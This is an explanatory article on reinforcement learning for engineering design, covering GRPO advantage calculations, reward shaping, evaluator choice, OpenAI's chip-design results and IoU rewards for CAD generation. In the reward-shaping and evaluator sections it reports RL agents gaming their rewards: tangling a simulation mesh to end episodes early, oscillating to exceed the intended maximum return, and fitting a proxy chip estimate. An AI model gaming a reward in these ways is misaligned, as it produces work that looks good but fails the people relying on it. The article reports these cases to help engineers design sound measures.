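# Reinforcement learning for engineering design: measuring success, and where a numerical reward fails

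## How reinforcement learning searches for a design

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It makes a choice, receives a score for the outcome, and adjusts itself so that choices followed by higher scores become more likely. RL became widely known through programs that learned to play Atari video games and board games. Engineers have since used it to design wing sections, extrusion dies, bicycle parts and computer chip layouts.

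Reinforcement learning appeals to designers partly because it needs no archive of good designs. It needs a way to score a design, usually a simulator or a checking program, and enough computing time to score thousands of them. But the score is all the program learns from, so a quality that the score leaves out can influence the result only by accident. Both points follow from a learning rule simple enough to work through by hand.

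### A bracket, one dimension at a time

Suppose a program has to choose the plate thickness, the length of each leg and the inner corner radius of a steel bracket that holds up a shelf. The *state* is the situation before each choice, here the current dimensions and the load the bracket must carry. An *action* is one change, such as adding a millimetre of thickness. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in each state. After every action, a simulation computes the bracket's weight and stress, and an evaluator turns those results into a single number, the *reward*. An *episode* is one run from the starting bracket to the finished one.

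The *return* adds up the rewards still to come. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, define it as a discounted sum:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, normally between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 81% of its value. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, so a step that temporarily makes the bracket worse can still be worth taking. For example, thickening the plate adds weight, but it may allow a large weight-saving hole two steps later.

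Ororbia and Warn set up structural design this way in *Discrete Structural Design Synthesis*, with whole designs as states and changes to them as actions. Fricke, Wolff and colleagues (2022) give a fuller example in *Investigation of reinforcement learning for shape optimization of profile extrusion dies*. An extrusion die is the channel through which a machine presses molten plastic to make window frames and similar profiles. Their program reshaped a two-dimensional channel by moving control points with 18 adjustable coordinates. In the step-by-step version, each of the 36 possible actions moved one coordinate up or down by a fixed amount, and the program ran a flow simulation after every move.

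The other version set all 18 coordinates at once, aiming for a finished design in a single step. The return of a one-step episode is the same as its reward, as *Optimal mesh generation for a non-iterative grid-converged solution of flow* (2024) notes for a similar set-up. *Direct shape optimization through deep reinforcement learning* (2019) describes an early example, in which a network outputs a list of numbers between −1 and 1 that fix the points of an outline, and a flow simulation scores the resulting shape. According to *A review on deep reinforcement learning for fluid mechanics* (2021), this approach turned a circle into wing-like sections after 1,000 to 3,000 simulations, for shapes with 3 to 12 parameters.

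Building a design in steps gives the program feedback along the way, but each step requires a simulation. Proposing the whole design at once takes fewer simulations per design, but the program then receives a single reward for all the dimensions, which doesn't show how much each one contributed. In the die study, the trained step-by-step policies needed more than 30 steps per channel, while the trained whole-design policies needed about one. Where Fricke and colleagues could train the same algorithm both ways, the whole-design version took longer to train.

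A language model that writes a CAD program falls between the two. It writes the program piece by piece, but nothing can score a half-written program, so it usually gets one reward, at the end.

### What one update does

Policy-gradient methods, the family that matters most here, change the policy directly. The program samples a design from the current policy and scores it. It compares the score with a reference score, roughly what the policy would have achieved on average. If the design did better, the program shifts the network's parameters so that this design becomes more probable; if it did worse, less probable. The size of the shift is proportional to the difference. For a whole design $a$ proposed in state $s$:

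$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, η for the step size, R for the score and b for the reference score. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of this design fastest. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the version for many steps, which replaces R with the return from each step onward and adds up the contributions.

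This method works without being given the relationship between the score and the dimensions. The expected score is the sum of π(a)R(a) over all designs, and only π depends on θ, so the gradient of the expected score is the sum of R(a)∇π(a). Since ∇π = π∇log π, that sum equals the average of R∇log π over designs drawn from the policy, which a program can estimate by sampling. The score enters only as a multiplier, so nobody has to differentiate the simulator. Subtracting b from the score leaves the average unchanged, because probabilities always sum to one, and a well-chosen b makes the estimate less noisy.

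Many RL algorithms train a second network to supply b. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for language models, dispenses with it. The program samples several answers to the same task and uses their mean score as the reference. It then divides by the standard deviation σ, so that each answer receives an *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

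which takes the place of R − b in the update. The full algorithm also limits how far a single update can move the policy and penalises drift away from a reference model. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, at first with rewards from fixed rules such as matching a known answer or running the generated code, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) recounts. A design task fits the same mould if a program can build the part and measure it.

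If four sampled brackets score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the deviations from it are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The squared deviations average 0.05, so the standard deviation is about 0.224. Dividing each deviation by this gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The best bracket gets three times the weight of the second best, and the worst is discouraged as strongly as the best is encouraged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that in a language model, every token (a word fragment the model writes) carries the advantage of the whole answer. A well-placed hole in the worst bracket therefore becomes less likely, as does every other feature of that bracket, and only many more samples can separate the good features from the bad.

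This calculation keeps only the relative spacing of the scores. Scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 produce exactly the same four advantages, even though all four brackets may be useless. So do scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, and if the simulator is only accurate to the second decimal place, the policy is learning from noise. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by σ, which keeps small differences small.

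If all four brackets instead score 0.6, every deviation and every advantage is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update. The same is true of any shared score, high or low. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often this happens when the score is pass or fail. If a fraction p of designs pass, the probability that a group of G samples all pass or all fail is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates, they put the share of such "silent" groups at 44% for groups of eight.

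When a design task is hard, many groups contain no passing design and so produce no update. Bay and Yearick's formula shows that if one bracket in twenty passes, about 66% of groups of eight contain no pass. Bay and Yearick also calculate that a group needs 11 samples for its average update to come within 5% of an unlimited group's when half the attempts succeed, and 69 when one in twenty does. A method called DAPO discards the groups that produce no update and samples more, but it still has to simulate the discarded designs. A graded score, which distinguishes a bracket that nearly holds from one that collapses at once, avoids much of this waste.

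The program cannot learn about qualities that the score leaves out. Suppose the score covers only weight and stress, and the bracket that scored 0.8 has an inner corner that no milling cutter can reach. Its advantage is still 1.34, the same as it would be for a bracket that any workshop could make. The score is the only term in the update that measures quality, since the gradient term only specifies how to make this design more probable. More samples or a larger network would not help, because neither adds information about machining. The update can still change the qualities that the score omits. If unreachable corners tend to go with low weight, the update makes those corners more common.

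### Reward shaping

Engineers often add intermediate rewards, a practice called *reward shaping*, so that the program has something to learn from before it first succeeds. These rewards are easy to get wrong. Fricke and colleagues gave their whole-design program a reward of 5 for hitting the target flow, a penalty equal to the remaining error for each miss, and −10 for a failed simulation, which ended the episode. One algorithm learned to tangle the simulation mesh on its first move, because −10 was a smaller penalty than the total for a long series of misses. In the step-by-step version, one run eventually pushed its return above 5, the intended maximum. A step away from the target carried a flat penalty of 0.5, while a step that closed four-fifths of the gap earned 0.8, so going back and forth increased the total reward. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a safer method, *potential-based*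 shaping, which gives each state a potential Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For the bracket, Φ could be minus the amount by which the stress exceeds its limit, so that every step towards a safe part earns something. Without discounting, these additions cancel to leave only the difference between the last potential and the first. A round trip therefore adds nothing, and the policy that was best before shaping remains the best.

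### Other ways to search, and when a policy pays

Engineers had automatic optimisers long before RL. Most of these also work from a score, but they differ in how strict the requirements on that score are.

| Method | How it chooses the next design | What it needs from the score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based optimisation | Follows the slope of the score with respect to the dimensions | A derivative, so the score must vary smoothly |
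| Evolutionary search | Varies and recombines the best members of a population | Often only a ranking |
| Simulated annealing | Makes a random change, keeps it if it helps, and sometimes keeps it if it hurts, ever more rarely as the run goes on | The difference between two scores |
| Bayesian optimisation | Fits a statistical model to past scores and tests where the model predicts a good result or is unsure | A number for each design; suited to costly tests |
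| Policy-gradient RL | Samples from a policy and shifts its probabilities | A number for each design, with differences between designs |

Switching optimiser can save computing time, but none of these methods can correct for a quality missing from the score.

RL also overlaps with evolutionary search. *Policy-based optimization* (2021) presents a one-step policy-gradient method that its developers regard as a kind of evolution strategy. Like evolution strategies, the method draws designs from a probability distribution and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. The main difference is that it shifts the distribution through ordinary neural-network training instead of a hand-designed rule.

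There is little reason to expect RL to outperform other methods on a single design problem. Fricke and colleagues write that it is "not necessarily superior" to classical algorithms in that case. Bleisinger, Keil and Eigner (2026), in *Comparison of evolutionary, reinforcement and active learning for simulation-based design space exploration*, tested the methods on a car's drivetrain, with five parameters such as tyre radius and gear ratios, and four goals covering fuel consumption and acceleration. Each method had ten runs of 100 simulations. The researchers measured hypervolume, which is larger when a method finds better trade-offs between the goals. The RL algorithm SAC had the highest mean (0.63), followed by active learning (0.57), an evolutionary algorithm (0.55), and another RL algorithm, A3C (0.49). Active learning runs its simulations where a predictive model is least certain. Only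 the gap between the two RL algorithms was statistically significant. This suggests that which RL algorithm is used matters at least as much as whether RL is used, though the test covered only one car model and 100 simulations per run.

The stronger argument for RL is that a trained policy can answer a new request from the same family of problems almost at once, whereas a conventional optimiser usually starts afresh when the requirements change. Fricke and colleagues trained for this in their first test by drawing a new target for the ratio between two outflows, from 0.1 to 2, in every episode. Once trained, a policy needed fewer than 50 steps for a new target, or a single step in the whole-design version. Most of their training runs took between 26 and 70 hours.

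Whether training is worthwhile depends on how many designs the policy will be used for. If training takes T simulations, and each design then takes s simulations with the trained policy or c with a conventional optimiser, the policy breaks even after T/(c − s) designs. On the more realistic of the two die problems, the most reliable step-by-step algorithm settled within about 75,000 training steps and then used somewhat over 30 per design. Assuming a conventional optimiser needs 500 simulations per die, the policy would break even after about 160 dies. If the optimiser needed 5,000, the policy would break even after about 15. Fricke and colleagues think even a gradient-based method would probably need more than 50 steps, but their experiments compare RL algorithms only with one another. Running eight simulations in parallel cut one of their training runs from 15.3 hours to 3.3, but it increased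 the total computation, by roughly 70% if each of the eight used as much hardware as the single simulation did.

The calculation also assumes that new tasks resemble the old ones. The die study does not establish how well a policy carries over to a channel of a different shape. Training can also require far more computation. A University of Calgary thesis, *Engineering Design Automation via Imitation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), puts the usual requirement at millions of design states and proposes a less demanding alternative, in which the program imitates the recorded decisions of human designers.

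Reuse was already a central concern in an early attempt to bring RL into everyday mechanical design. In *Reinforcement Learning for Engineering Design Automation*, Dworschak, Dietze and colleagues (2022) addressed a shortage of past designs to learn from. Many manufacturers have only a few dissimilar designs or a short product history, which is too little for methods that learn from past designs, whereas RL produces its own data. They used parametric CAD models, in which a list of dimensions determines the geometry, as the environment, and turned the engineering requirements into the reward function. They tested the approach on performance-oriented bicycle parts.

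The algorithm was deep Q-learning, in which the network estimates the return of each available action and the program mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. A policy-gradient network learns something different, but what it learns depends just as much on the reward. Dworschak and colleagues also listed the settings that an engineer must choose before training, proposed indicators for estimating the training effort, and studied what happens when an agent trained on one part is applied to a related one. In a set-up like theirs, the designer's judgement goes mainly into choosing which dimensions the CAD model leaves free and how to turn the requirements into a reward, and a requirement missing from both the model and the reward does not constrain the part.

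## Deciding whether a design task has a usable measure of success

Before choosing an algorithm, an engineer has to find out whether anything can score designs well enough for a program to learn from the scores. Most tasks have several possible evaluators, and the cheapest is rarely the one engineers trust most. The table ranks the usual evaluators by how strongly a good result shows that a design works. The costs are rough and vary widely between fields.

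| Evaluator | Engineering example | Cost per trial | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof or exact check | Proving that a rewritten circuit behaves like the original | Seconds to days; some proofs never finish | None on the stated property, but the statement may omit something |
| Physical measurement | Loading a bracket until it breaks; running a processor on a test board | Minutes to months | Sensor noise, and too few test conditions |
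| Validated simulation | Flow simulation of an extrusion die | Seconds to hours | Small in the range that engineers have checked, unknown outside it |
| Proxy | Estimated wire length in a chip layout, as in Google's AlphaChip | Often under a second | Gains that disappear in the finished product |
| Comparison with a reference | Overlap between a generated part and an existing CAD model | Often under a second | Low scores for good designs that differ from the reference |
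| Judgement | An engineer or a language model reviewing a drawing | Minutes for a person, seconds for a model | Inconsistency, and a preference for designs that look right |

A highly ranked measure can still cover only part of what matters in a design. A proof that two circuits behave identically is conclusive about their behavior, but it doesn't show how hot either one runs. Comparison with a reference ranks below a proxy because a proxy estimates some aspect of performance, whereas similarity to an existing part is useful only to the extent that the part is good.

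### Proofs, tests and measurements on a processor

Engineers describe a digital circuit in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies what the circuit computes and stores in each clock cycle. *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, explains why ordinary tests may not catch a faulty rewrite of this code. Suppose the new code removes one storage register between two processing stages. Tests that send data straight through will probably pass. But if the next stage pauses just as a new request arrives, the circuit may have nowhere to hold the earlier result, and may lose it or deliver it twice. An equivalence checker starts the original and rewritten circuits from a legal reset state, matches their internal states, and tries to prove that every legal sequence of inputs produces the behaviour the interface requires.

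Speed is harder to prove, so engineers measure or simulate it. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) had language-model agents develop a small processor under human supervision. The agents could run their designs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. For one design, 8,000 rounds of a standard benchmark took 3.91 hours in simulation and 24.5 minutes on the FPGA, including the time to turn the code into an FPGA configuration. Once the configuration existed, loading it and collecting a result took about 27.5 seconds.

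A full-length simulation of an earlier candidate reproduced the board's cycle count, but the result came more than three hours later. Shortening the test to save time was risky, however. That candidate had a new branch predictor, the part of a processor that guesses which instructions come next, and it beat the old version over ten rounds but needed 9.98% more cycles over 8,000. It used 2.62% fewer cycles up to round 237, then entered a slow state that it never left, because another predictor kept making memory reads wait. From Itoh and Kadomoto's figures, the early gain would have run out at about round 300, so any shorter test would have favoured the worse design.

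An FPGA gives reliable cycle counts, but its clock speed and power consumption do not carry over to a custom chip. Measuring a custom chip requires manufacturing it first, which is too slow to do for every reward in a training run. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the company's first chip took nine months to go from initial design to tapeout, when a finished design goes to the factory.

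### Questions to ask before training

Can the evaluator score every design that the policy may produce? An untrained policy proposes designs that no engineer would bother to simulate. In chemical process design, which means choosing a plant's reactors, separation columns and connections, automatic methods that generate whole plants often run into simulations that fail to converge on a solution (Gao and Schweidtmann, 2024, *Deep reinforcement learning for process design*). The engineer then has to decide what score to give those designs. A failed simulation may mean that the plant is impossible, or only that the solver started from a poor guess. Similarly, an equivalence checker that runs out of time has not found a fault. If every unfinished check scores zero, the policy learns to avoid designs that are hard to check, and some of those may be good. If the penalty is too mild, the policy may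 learn to cause failures, as in the die study, where one algorithm tangled its mesh to end the episode early.

The evaluator also has to remain valid for the designs the search will reach, which are often outside the range it was calibrated for. *CHIA* (2026), which presents an open-source framework for AI-driven chip design, includes a direct test of this. An agent tried to raise the clock speed of an open-source processor core, using a tool that estimated the result for Sky130, an older, openly documented manufacturing process. The researchers ran each version through the same kind of estimate for a commercial 16-nanometre process and hid the results from the agent. Only the first improvement carried over, while the later changes improved the Sky130 estimate without making the processor faster in general. The hidden second evaluator is worth copying because it reveals when the search has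 started to fit the peculiarities of the first.

Some designs never get a second check of this kind. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* describes VerCore, a processor whose layout relied on an academic model of a 7-nanometre-class process. When the article was published, VerCore existed only in simulation.

Early in training, nearly every design is bad, so the evaluator must distinguish poor designs from worse ones, which a pass-or-fail test cannot do. An engineer can check this in an afternoon by scoring 50 designs from the untrained policy, then scoring one of them several times if the evaluator is noisy. If 48 of the 50 get the same score, or if scores vary no more between designs than between repeats of the same design, the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

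Finally, the measure may leave out something that matters. One way to find out is to list the complaints a customer or manufacturer might make about a finished design, then check which of them would not have lowered its score. Most of the process-design work Gao and Schweidtmann reviewed optimised a single economic objective, and they note that the agents did not account for fluctuations in demand or in energy and raw-material prices. A plant that earns the most at today's prices could get the top score and still lose money next year if prices change.

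### What 10,000 trials cost

Suppose training needs 10,000 trials. With a one-second simulation, one machine finishes in 2 hours and 47 minutes. With a one-hour simulation, it needs 417 days. A hundred machines would cut these times to 100 seconds and a little over four days, but the total amount of computing would stay the same. At $1 per machine-hour, the fast simulation costs $2.78 and the slow one $10,000.

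Ten thousand trials is also a modest number. The die study used 75,000 training steps, which would take eight and a half years on a single machine at an hour per simulation. In a week, one machine can run 168 one-hour trials, or 21 GRPO groups of eight. If one design in twenty passes a pass-or-fail test, only about seven of those groups will contain a pass.

A common compromise is to search with a fast evaluator and check the best results with a slow one. Running 10,000 one-second trials and then simulating the top 50 for an hour each takes about 53 hours on one machine. Of the 17 process design studies that Gao and Schweidtmann tabulate, 11 used shortcut models, which are quick but can be inaccurate. In one of their own earlier studies, they made a similar compromise by training the program first on a shortcut simulator and then on a rigorous one.

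The second check matters more as the number of trials grows. If all 10,000 designs are equally good and the fast simulator makes independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2%, the highest error will be on average about 3.85 standard deviations above zero. The winning design will therefore appear about 7.7% better than the rest, and measuring it again will correct the overestimate. Consistent errors are harder to correct. If the fast evaluator consistently gives the wrong designs higher scores, as the ten-round processor test did, the best design may never reach the shortlist.

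When the evaluator is slow, it may be better to start from a program that has knowledge of the field built in. Itoh and Kadomoto's records for three changes to their processor list only 29 candidates. The agents simulated 27 of them, built FPGA configurations for six and ran two on the board. A policy that began with random circuits could not have succeeded with so few candidates.

### OpenAI's circuit designs

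OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (18 November 2026) describes circuits that its language models improved for Jalapeño, OpenAI's chip for running AI models, and for the chip maker AMD. According to 雷峰网, the model rewrote the RTL code in the AMD work. Synopsys design tools then checked whether each rewrite preserved the module's behaviour and estimated its power, performance and area (PPA). Rewrites therefore had to preserve the module's behaviour, and the PPA estimates were used to compare those that did.

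Synthesis tools, which turn RTL code into logic gates, already simplify circuits. But they work within the structure set by the code, including where it stores intermediate results, and the model could change that structure. 雷峰网 gives the example of a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of numbers and adds the products. Adding the products one at a time takes 15 steps, but adding pairs in parallel at each step reduces this to four, with the same number of additions.

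*AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives most of the same figures as 雷峰网. The evidence for these figures is stronger for some projects than for others.

| Design | Reported result | Strongest evidence reported |
|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño multiplier | About 15% less cell area; delay down from two clock cycles to one | Confirmed in silicon |
| Jalapeño adder | About 15% less cell area; delay still two cycles | Confirmed in silicon |
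| Jalapeño vector and matrix units | About 13% and 10% less cell area | OpenAI's estimates; changes confirmed in silicon |
| Blocks of AMD's flagship GPU | PPA better by up to 14% | Design tools; some changes are in a chip design sent for manufacture |
| Blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU | PPA better by a single-digit percentage | Verified by AMD; no silicon result |
| Two small RISC-V processors | Benchmark scores only | Functional tests and estimated clock speed |

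Even Jalapeño's results can be only partly "confirmed in silicon". A working chip can show that the new circuits compute correctly at the intended speed. But the 13% saving compares them with an older version that the finished chip does not contain, so the older version's size still has to come from the design tools.

Measurements of the whole chip do not isolate the contribution of these circuits either. OpenAI reported in August that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as the systems it was compared with, and the research firm SemiAnalysis ran its own benchmark at OpenAI's labs. Those results also reflect the chip's memory, network and software. OpenAI's figures also depend on its choice to divide by each chip's rated power. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts but drew no more than 550 in sustained use on the workloads tested.

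The AMD figure is harder to interpret. "Up to 14%" describes the best result, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much of it came from power, speed or area. It also has not published the altered circuits, the types of equivalence check or the number of versions the model tried in each round. The figure applies to particular blocks, so it does not mean a whole GPU will be 14% faster. Wiring can also reduce a gain that appears at synthesis. For example, two operations that share one adder need fewer gates, but the extra selectors and longer wires may cancel the saving. Still, AMD put some of the changes into a design it sent for manufacture, which is stronger evidence than a benchmark score. The work took less than five months, and OpenAI equates it with about a year of normal engineering progress.

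The RISC-V benchmark is the most fully described part, but its measure of success has a clear gap. OpenAI gave five models two open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, and asked them either to speed up the existing code or to write a new processor from a specification. A design scored zero if it failed the functional tests or took up more than 16 times the original area. Otherwise, its score combined the instructions completed per cycle on hidden programs with an estimated clock frequency. Over 9,881 scored runs, all five models scored higher when they started from the specification. On that task, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the test, averaged over 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex, on a normalised scale. But a new processor could leave out the original's performance counters or some of its extra instructions, and the area limit was loose. 凤凰网 reports OpenAI's caveat that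 the higher scores therefore do not fully translate into better products.

These accounts all describe a trained model searching with feedback. Neither 凤凰网 nor 雷峰网 reports that OpenAI used the tools' results to update the model's parameters, as RL training on this task would. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes a similar description from Brockman, OpenAI's president, who spoke of pouring computing power into components that people had already optimised. The same check and estimates could supply a reward, so the work is good evidence that circuit design has a usable measure, though it doesn't show what RL would achieve with that measure.

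That may change. OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, AI for Chip Design* lists model training among the chip-design team's skills. In October, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) reported plans for a specialised model that will operate the design tools itself. 凤凰网's account does not specify how OpenAI will train the model.

### Chemical process design

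Chemical plant design also has a workable measure of success, usually a cost or profit computed from a simulation of the plant. Gao and Schweidtmann nevertheless question whether RL is a sensible way to optimise it. In the usual set-up, an RL program builds a flowsheet, the diagram of a plant, one unit at a time. It picks an open stream, attaches a reactor or a separation column, and chooses the unit's size and operating conditions. A simulator then evaluates the result, and the program receives a reward when the flowsheet is complete.

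Their main objection is that the problem is static. RL suits decisions that follow one another in time, such as those made in running a plant while conditions change. The company Yokogawa has used it to operate an industrial chemical process since 2022. A steady-state plant design is a single fixed choice, and the order in which a program adds the units has no physical meaning. Treating this choice as a sequence usually takes many more simulations than a conventional optimiser needs. However, simulations converge more readily when a flowsheet grows step by step, and the unfinished versions may provide useful information.

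A trained policy's speed on new problems is also less valuable here than it was for the extrusion dies, because engineers designing a plant can usually wait for a long optimisation. Fast answers would help if simulation software suggested options as an engineer worked, or if a larger study required thousands of small designs. But in most of the studies that Gao and Schweidtmann reviewed, the program was trained to solve one case and had to be retrained for a new one, so the number of designs in the break-even calculation is one. Gao and Schweidtmann write that such studies "merge the drawbacks of both worlds", because they require training but then make no use of the trained policy.

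Part of the difficulty is how the program represents a plant. Most of the studies listed the units or streams in a table in an arbitrary order. Five units can be ordered in 120 ways, and an ordinary neural network may treat each ordering as a different plant. Networks that operate on the graph of connections avoid this, which should make reuse easier, but in 2024 Gao and Schweidtmann still considered the choice between tables and graphs an open question.

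They also found no clear benchmarks against established methods, so they conclude that RL's suitability remains unproven, not that it fails. The drivetrain comparison by Bleisinger and colleagues is the kind of test they call for, but results for five car parameters are weak evidence about the layout of a chemical plant. In their view, RL is better suited to designing a plant together with its operation, for example when the supply of renewable energy fluctuates. That problem does unfold over time, but it also requires a dynamic simulation, so each trial takes more computation.

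## Scoring a design against a reference part

In computer-aided design (CAD) generation, a language model receives a picture, drawing or description of a part and writes a program that builds the part as a solid. Most of these programs use CadQuery, a Python library whose commands draw outlines, extrude them into solids and cut holes. Similarity to a reference part has become the usual reward because similarity is quick to compute and researchers have large collections of finished parts.

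A reward computed from the shape also lets a model train on parts that have no CadQuery program to imitate. Many collections store the shape of each part without such a program.

### From program to reward

In *ConCAD* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a program from a single image of a part. The evaluator runs the program in a separate process with a time limit, because generated code may crash or loop forever. If the program fails, runs out of time or builds a solid with no volume, the geometric reward is zero and the evaluator skips the comparison with the reference.

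Next comes alignment. A single image doesn't show how large a part is, and two correct programs may place the same part in different positions. The evaluator therefore moves each solid's centre of mass to the origin and divides its coordinates by

$$\ell = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\mathbf{I})}{2V}},$$

where **I** is the moment-of-inertia tensor and V the volume. This length is the root-mean-square distance of the material from the centre, which is 50 mm for a 100 mm cube. The evaluator then lines up the solids' principal axes. Because an axis can point either way, it tries four rotations as well as the original orientation and keeps the one with the largest overlap.

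The overlap measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that the two solids share divided by the volume that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\operatorname{vol}(A \cap B)}{\operatorname{vol}(A \cup B)}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the volume two solids share divided by the total volume they cover together. Identical solids score 1 and solids that don't overlap score 0. Zhai and colleagues estimate IoU from 8,192 random points in a box around both solids, dividing the number of points inside both by the number inside at least one.

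The alignment step partly determines what the reward measures. After rescaling, a 10 mm cube matches a 100 mm cube perfectly, which is reasonable for an image without dimensions but a serious fault for a drawing that gives them. *CADENA* (Kabisov, Savrasov and colleagues, 2026) keeps every part in a fixed frame, so errors of size and position lower the score. Scoring this way reduced the mean IoU of an earlier system, cadrille, from 92.9% to 89.7% on DeepCAD, a large collection of mostly simple parts. However, such strict scoring can hinder training. *DrawScore* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) rescaled the parts during RL because its model often got the size wrong, and every candidate in a group would otherwise have scored zero.

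Giving failed programs a zero also favours simple shapes. Suppose a part fills 60% of the block that encloses it. A plain block then scores 0.6 every time. A detailed program that scores 0.9 when it runs, but runs only half the time, averages 0.45. Training pushes the policy towards the block until the detailed programs run at least two-thirds of the time.

The incentive is stronger if the reward checks only that the program runs, and Zhai and colleagues warn that a model may then converge on producing cubes. Chen and colleagues measured a milder effect when they gave a model a reward of 1 for any valid solid and 0 otherwise. The share of valid outputs rose from 75.2% to 86.9%, but the surface F-score, which measures how much of the generated and reference surfaces lies within a small tolerance of each other, fell from 0.307 to 0.191.

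### Rewarding the finished part or each step

*Ortho2CAD* (Joglekar, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) rewards only the finished part. The model writes a whole program from an engineering drawing, and its reward is the part's IoU with the reference solid, or zero if the program is invalid. It was first trained by imitation on DeepCAD, then with RL on the Fusion 360 Gallery, a collection of human designs without CadQuery programs. On 100 test parts from that collection, RL raised the mean IoU from 0.370 to 0.560, and every program ran. IoU also rose from 0.350 to 0.517 on a third collection not used in training, but fell from 0.792 to 0.776 on DeepCAD. RL took 100 hours on four H100 GPUs. However, GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model with no training for the task, reached 0.817 on the Fusion 360 parts when it could compare projections of its part with the drawing and revise its program.

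Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *SOV-CAD*, instead build the part one operation at a time and reward each operation with the change in IoU:

$$r_t = \mathrm{IoU}(M_t, M_{\text{target}}) - \mathrm{IoU}(M_{t-1}, M_{\text{target}})$$

Here $M_t$ is the solid after step t. The reward has the same form as potential-based shaping, with IoU as the potential and no discounting, so the rewards for a whole part add up to its final IoU. Feng and colleagues considered it impractical to run CAD software during training, so their model learned from 39,430 recorded construction sequences, with the IoU after each step calculated in advance.

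Kabisov and colleagues do run the software during training. Their model proposes 32 possible next operations from each partly built shape, and the reward for each is the IoU of the resulting solid. Rewarding the IoU is equivalent to rewarding the gain in IoU, because all 32 candidates start from the same shape and GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. On MCB, a collection of real mechanical components, RL raised the mean IoU from 75.2% to 88.2% and cut the share of invalid outputs from 12.0% to 0.7%. The mean IoUs cover only valid solids, so if the parts that failed before RL were harder than average, the true improvement in IoU is larger than 13 points.

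Because this training rewards only the immediate effect of each operation, it can discourage a good plan. Suppose the reference part is a 100 × 100 × 10 mm plate with a square tube standing on it, 60 mm wide and 50 mm tall, with 2 mm walls. The plate alone has an IoU of 0.81. A designer might add a solid block and then hollow it out, but the block lowers the IoU to 0.44 before the pocket raises it to 1. A one-step reward penalises the block, though the model can avoid the penalty by drawing the hollow wall in a single operation. With Feng and colleagues' rewards, both routes earn the same total, so an algorithm that optimises the total over the whole sequence does not discourage the block.

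### A cube with a missing hole

Suppose the reference is a 100 mm cube with a hole 10 mm wide and 20 mm deep. The hole has a volume of π × 5² × 20 ≈ 1,571 mm³, or 0.157% of the cube. A model that leaves out the hole gets an IoU of about 0.998, though the part may be useless if the hole is meant for a bolt. A model that includes the hole but makes the cube 0.157 mm too long in one direction gets the same score.

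Random sampling makes the difference even harder to measure. Of 8,192 points spread over the cube, about 13 would fall inside the missing hole, give or take 3 or 4. For a hole half as wide and half as deep, the expected number is 1.6, and about one estimate in five would have no points inside the hole.

How much this matters in training depends on the other candidates in the group. If four candidates are identical except that one has the hole, GRPO divides by the very small standard deviation of their scores and gives that candidate an advantage of 1.73. In practice the candidates also differ in their outer dimensions, and making the cube 1 mm too long lowers the score about six times as much as omitting the hole. Joglekar and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, so the candidate with the hole gets an advantage of only 0.0012 even when the four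 are otherwise identical.

Small gains can also end a run early. The system in *StepCAD* (2026) builds a part step by step and stops once an operation improves the IoU by less than 0.001. Drilling a hole 8 mm wide and 16 mm deep in the cube improves the IoU by only 0.0008, so the run would end even if the part needed three more holes.

### How quickly small errors lose their weight

Chen and colleagues explain this with a formula that covers most of the common measures. Each measure takes a set of points on one model, finds how far each point is from the other model, converts the distance into a penalty and averages the penalties. A local error therefore lowers the score by the share of the points it affects multiplied by their average penalty.

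If the error shrinks by a factor t, both parts of that product can shrink. The share of affected points falls as $t^k$, where k is the dimension of the set: 3 for a solid, 2 for a surface and 1 for lines. The average penalty falls as $t^q$, where q describes how the penalty grows with distance. For a penalty proportional to distance, q is 1. For a penalty that reaches a ceiling once the distance passes a tolerance, q is 0, because a smaller error beyond the tolerance still gets the full penalty. Together:

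$$w(t) \approx t^{\,k+q}\, w(1)$$

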